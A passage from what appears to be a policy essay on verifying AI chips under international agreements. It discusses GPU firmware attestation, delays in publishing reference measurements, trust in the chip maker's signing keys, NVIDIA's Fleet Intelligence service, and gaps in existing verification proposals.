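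*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the operator and the verifier could create the reference measurements together without revealing the operator's code. The operator would load its software into a protected environment that emulates a compliant boot, and the verifier would receive only the resulting measurements. The verifier would need other reasons to trust the hardware running that environment. Someone would also have to establish that the software is compliant, since emulating the boot only links a measurement to a particular piece of code.

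The two sides would have to repeat this for each release of the private software, so frequent releases would make it a routine part of the operator's build process. Until they automate it, the operator could reduce the work by moving frequently changing code out of the part the verifier relies on.

Makers may have a different objection, which is that early publication can disclose their plans. NVIDIA's catalogue identifiers, such as those IETF lists, include version numbers, so competitors and attackers can learn from an entry published a week early that a release is coming. If the release is a security fix, the entry might prompt attackers to look for the flaw.

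A maker could avoid most of this by sending only the hash under a neutral label and publishing the full manifest on release day. The verifier would know which value to accept but not the version number or the contents. NVIDIA already publishes manifests for some pre-release drivers, so it evidently accepts early disclosure in some cases.

### Relying on the maker's signature

An outside verifier still depends on the maker even if it receives new measurements promptly. NVIDIA certifies the key a GPU uses to sign its evidence, and it also signs the reference values. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) lists trust in the maker's key hierarchy as a requirement of NVIDIA's method. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) makes the general point that hardware attestation still requires trust, but shifts it to the maker's endorsements and the verifier's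 independence.

This matters little to a customer who already trusts NVIDIA, but much more to a state that is checking another state's chips and suspects the maker of helping to hide a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers this case and warns that firmware that helps measure itself could conceal malicious code. The verifier might have to open some chips and scan the memory that holds the firmware, ideally only the part that stores the first code to run.

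The same paper suggests revoking the maker's keys so that a chosen verifier, instead of the maker, approves software. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes sharing that authority among an agreement's participants, so that a device accepts new firmware only if all or a large fraction of them sign it. Either arrangement removes the publication lag but lets a signer delay every update.

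An independent verifier's software can also be out of date. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes tests on an H200 with an existing verifier, trustee, which did not fully support checking that GPU's measurements. Publishing a hash promptly wouldn't help a verifier that can't yet use it. Outside verifiers therefore also need notice of new chip models and report formats, probably months in advance.

### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

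The deployed service closest to the one in the example is NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, which became generally available in 2026. Its agent collects inventory data and sends each GPU's signed measurements to NVIDIA's attestation service, and the operator sees a pass or fail on a dashboard. The checks run daily or on demand.

NVIDIA says the service draws on its experience running hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and that the cloud companies Lambda and IREN had early access. So daily attestation of large fleets is now a commercial product, at least for part of the server. NVIDIA is well placed to avoid publication lag for its own firmware, because it builds the firmware, generates the reference values and runs the verifier. Its announcement gives neither a false alarm rate nor the time the service takes to accept new measurements after a release.

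Fleet Intelligence is unsuitable as an outside verifier in its present form. The chip maker both runs it and issues the reference values, so it isn't independent. It attests only Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, although it monitors older Hopper GPUs, including the H100, in other ways. Its integrity check covers GPU firmware and configuration, so the operator's host software would need a separate check.

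The operator also chooses whether to take part. In its first announcement, NVIDIA described the service as opt-in software that customers install themselves, with read-only access and no kill switch. These terms suit an operator that wants to find its own faults, but an operator with something to hide could leave the agent off some servers or show an outsider only favourable reports.

An outside verifier could use the same technical design but change who controls it. It would send its own random numbers to the chips, receive the signed evidence directly and keep a copy. It would also need an independent inventory, so that an absent chip counts as a failure. The agent is open source, so both sides can inspect what it sends.

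### What verification proposals say about updates

Proposals from 2025 and 2026 for verifying AI chips contain little about how a verifier would learn new measurements. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals for international agreements into 34 categories. Four of the proposals include on-chip verification and three include licensing through firmware, but no category covers updating firmware or maintaining reference values. The categories are broad, so a proposal may still discuss updates in passing.

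The omission could have serious consequences because Koopmanschap and Barten treat a regime as technically sufficient if, among other things, hardware is powered off wherever verification can't provide assurance. Applying that rule literally to the example would mean switching off 6,667 legitimate chips because a list was three days late.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* expects remote attestation based on existing commercial technology in the near term, but rates versions that could withstand a hostile state as still needing research. Its entry on remote attestation covers signed firmware, secure boot and licence renewal, but includes no step for adding new measurements.

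*Verifying International Agreements on AI* goes further than the others in its treatment of joint measurements and signing keys. It also considers how to show that the required firmware stays in place between checks. One option is a hardware counter that detects firmware swaps. Another is to query chips at random times and require a fast reply, which would stop an operator from restoring the approved firmware just before a daily report. More frequent queries would also multiply the false reports during a lag, since the number of false reports is inversely proportional to p.

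Other papers discuss updates mainly as a way to change the rules on a chip. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, updates must be mandatory if chips have to obey new rules. They can be voluntary if chips only have to attest to how someone used them, because the attestation identifies the set of rules in force. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes protection against firmware rollback as critical for rules that change over time. A verifier in any of these systems still has to know which measurement corresponds to which rules.

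The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, says a software update could add a location check that measures a signal's travel time and places a chip within about 50 miles. If that check is part of the measured software, installing it changes the chip's measurement, and the verifier then needs to know which later releases still include it. The bill also allows on-site audits, which don't depend on reference values. In mid-November 2026, the bill was one of three chip-security bills that might become part of the Senate's defence authorisation bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

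Another line of research avoids most of the problem by observing chips from outside. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device with network taps that records a cluster's traffic for later verification. A new GPU driver can't cause a hash mismatch here, because the verifier examines the traffic instead of the chip's firmware. But the verifier must work out from that traffic what the chips computed, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes as an unsolved problem.
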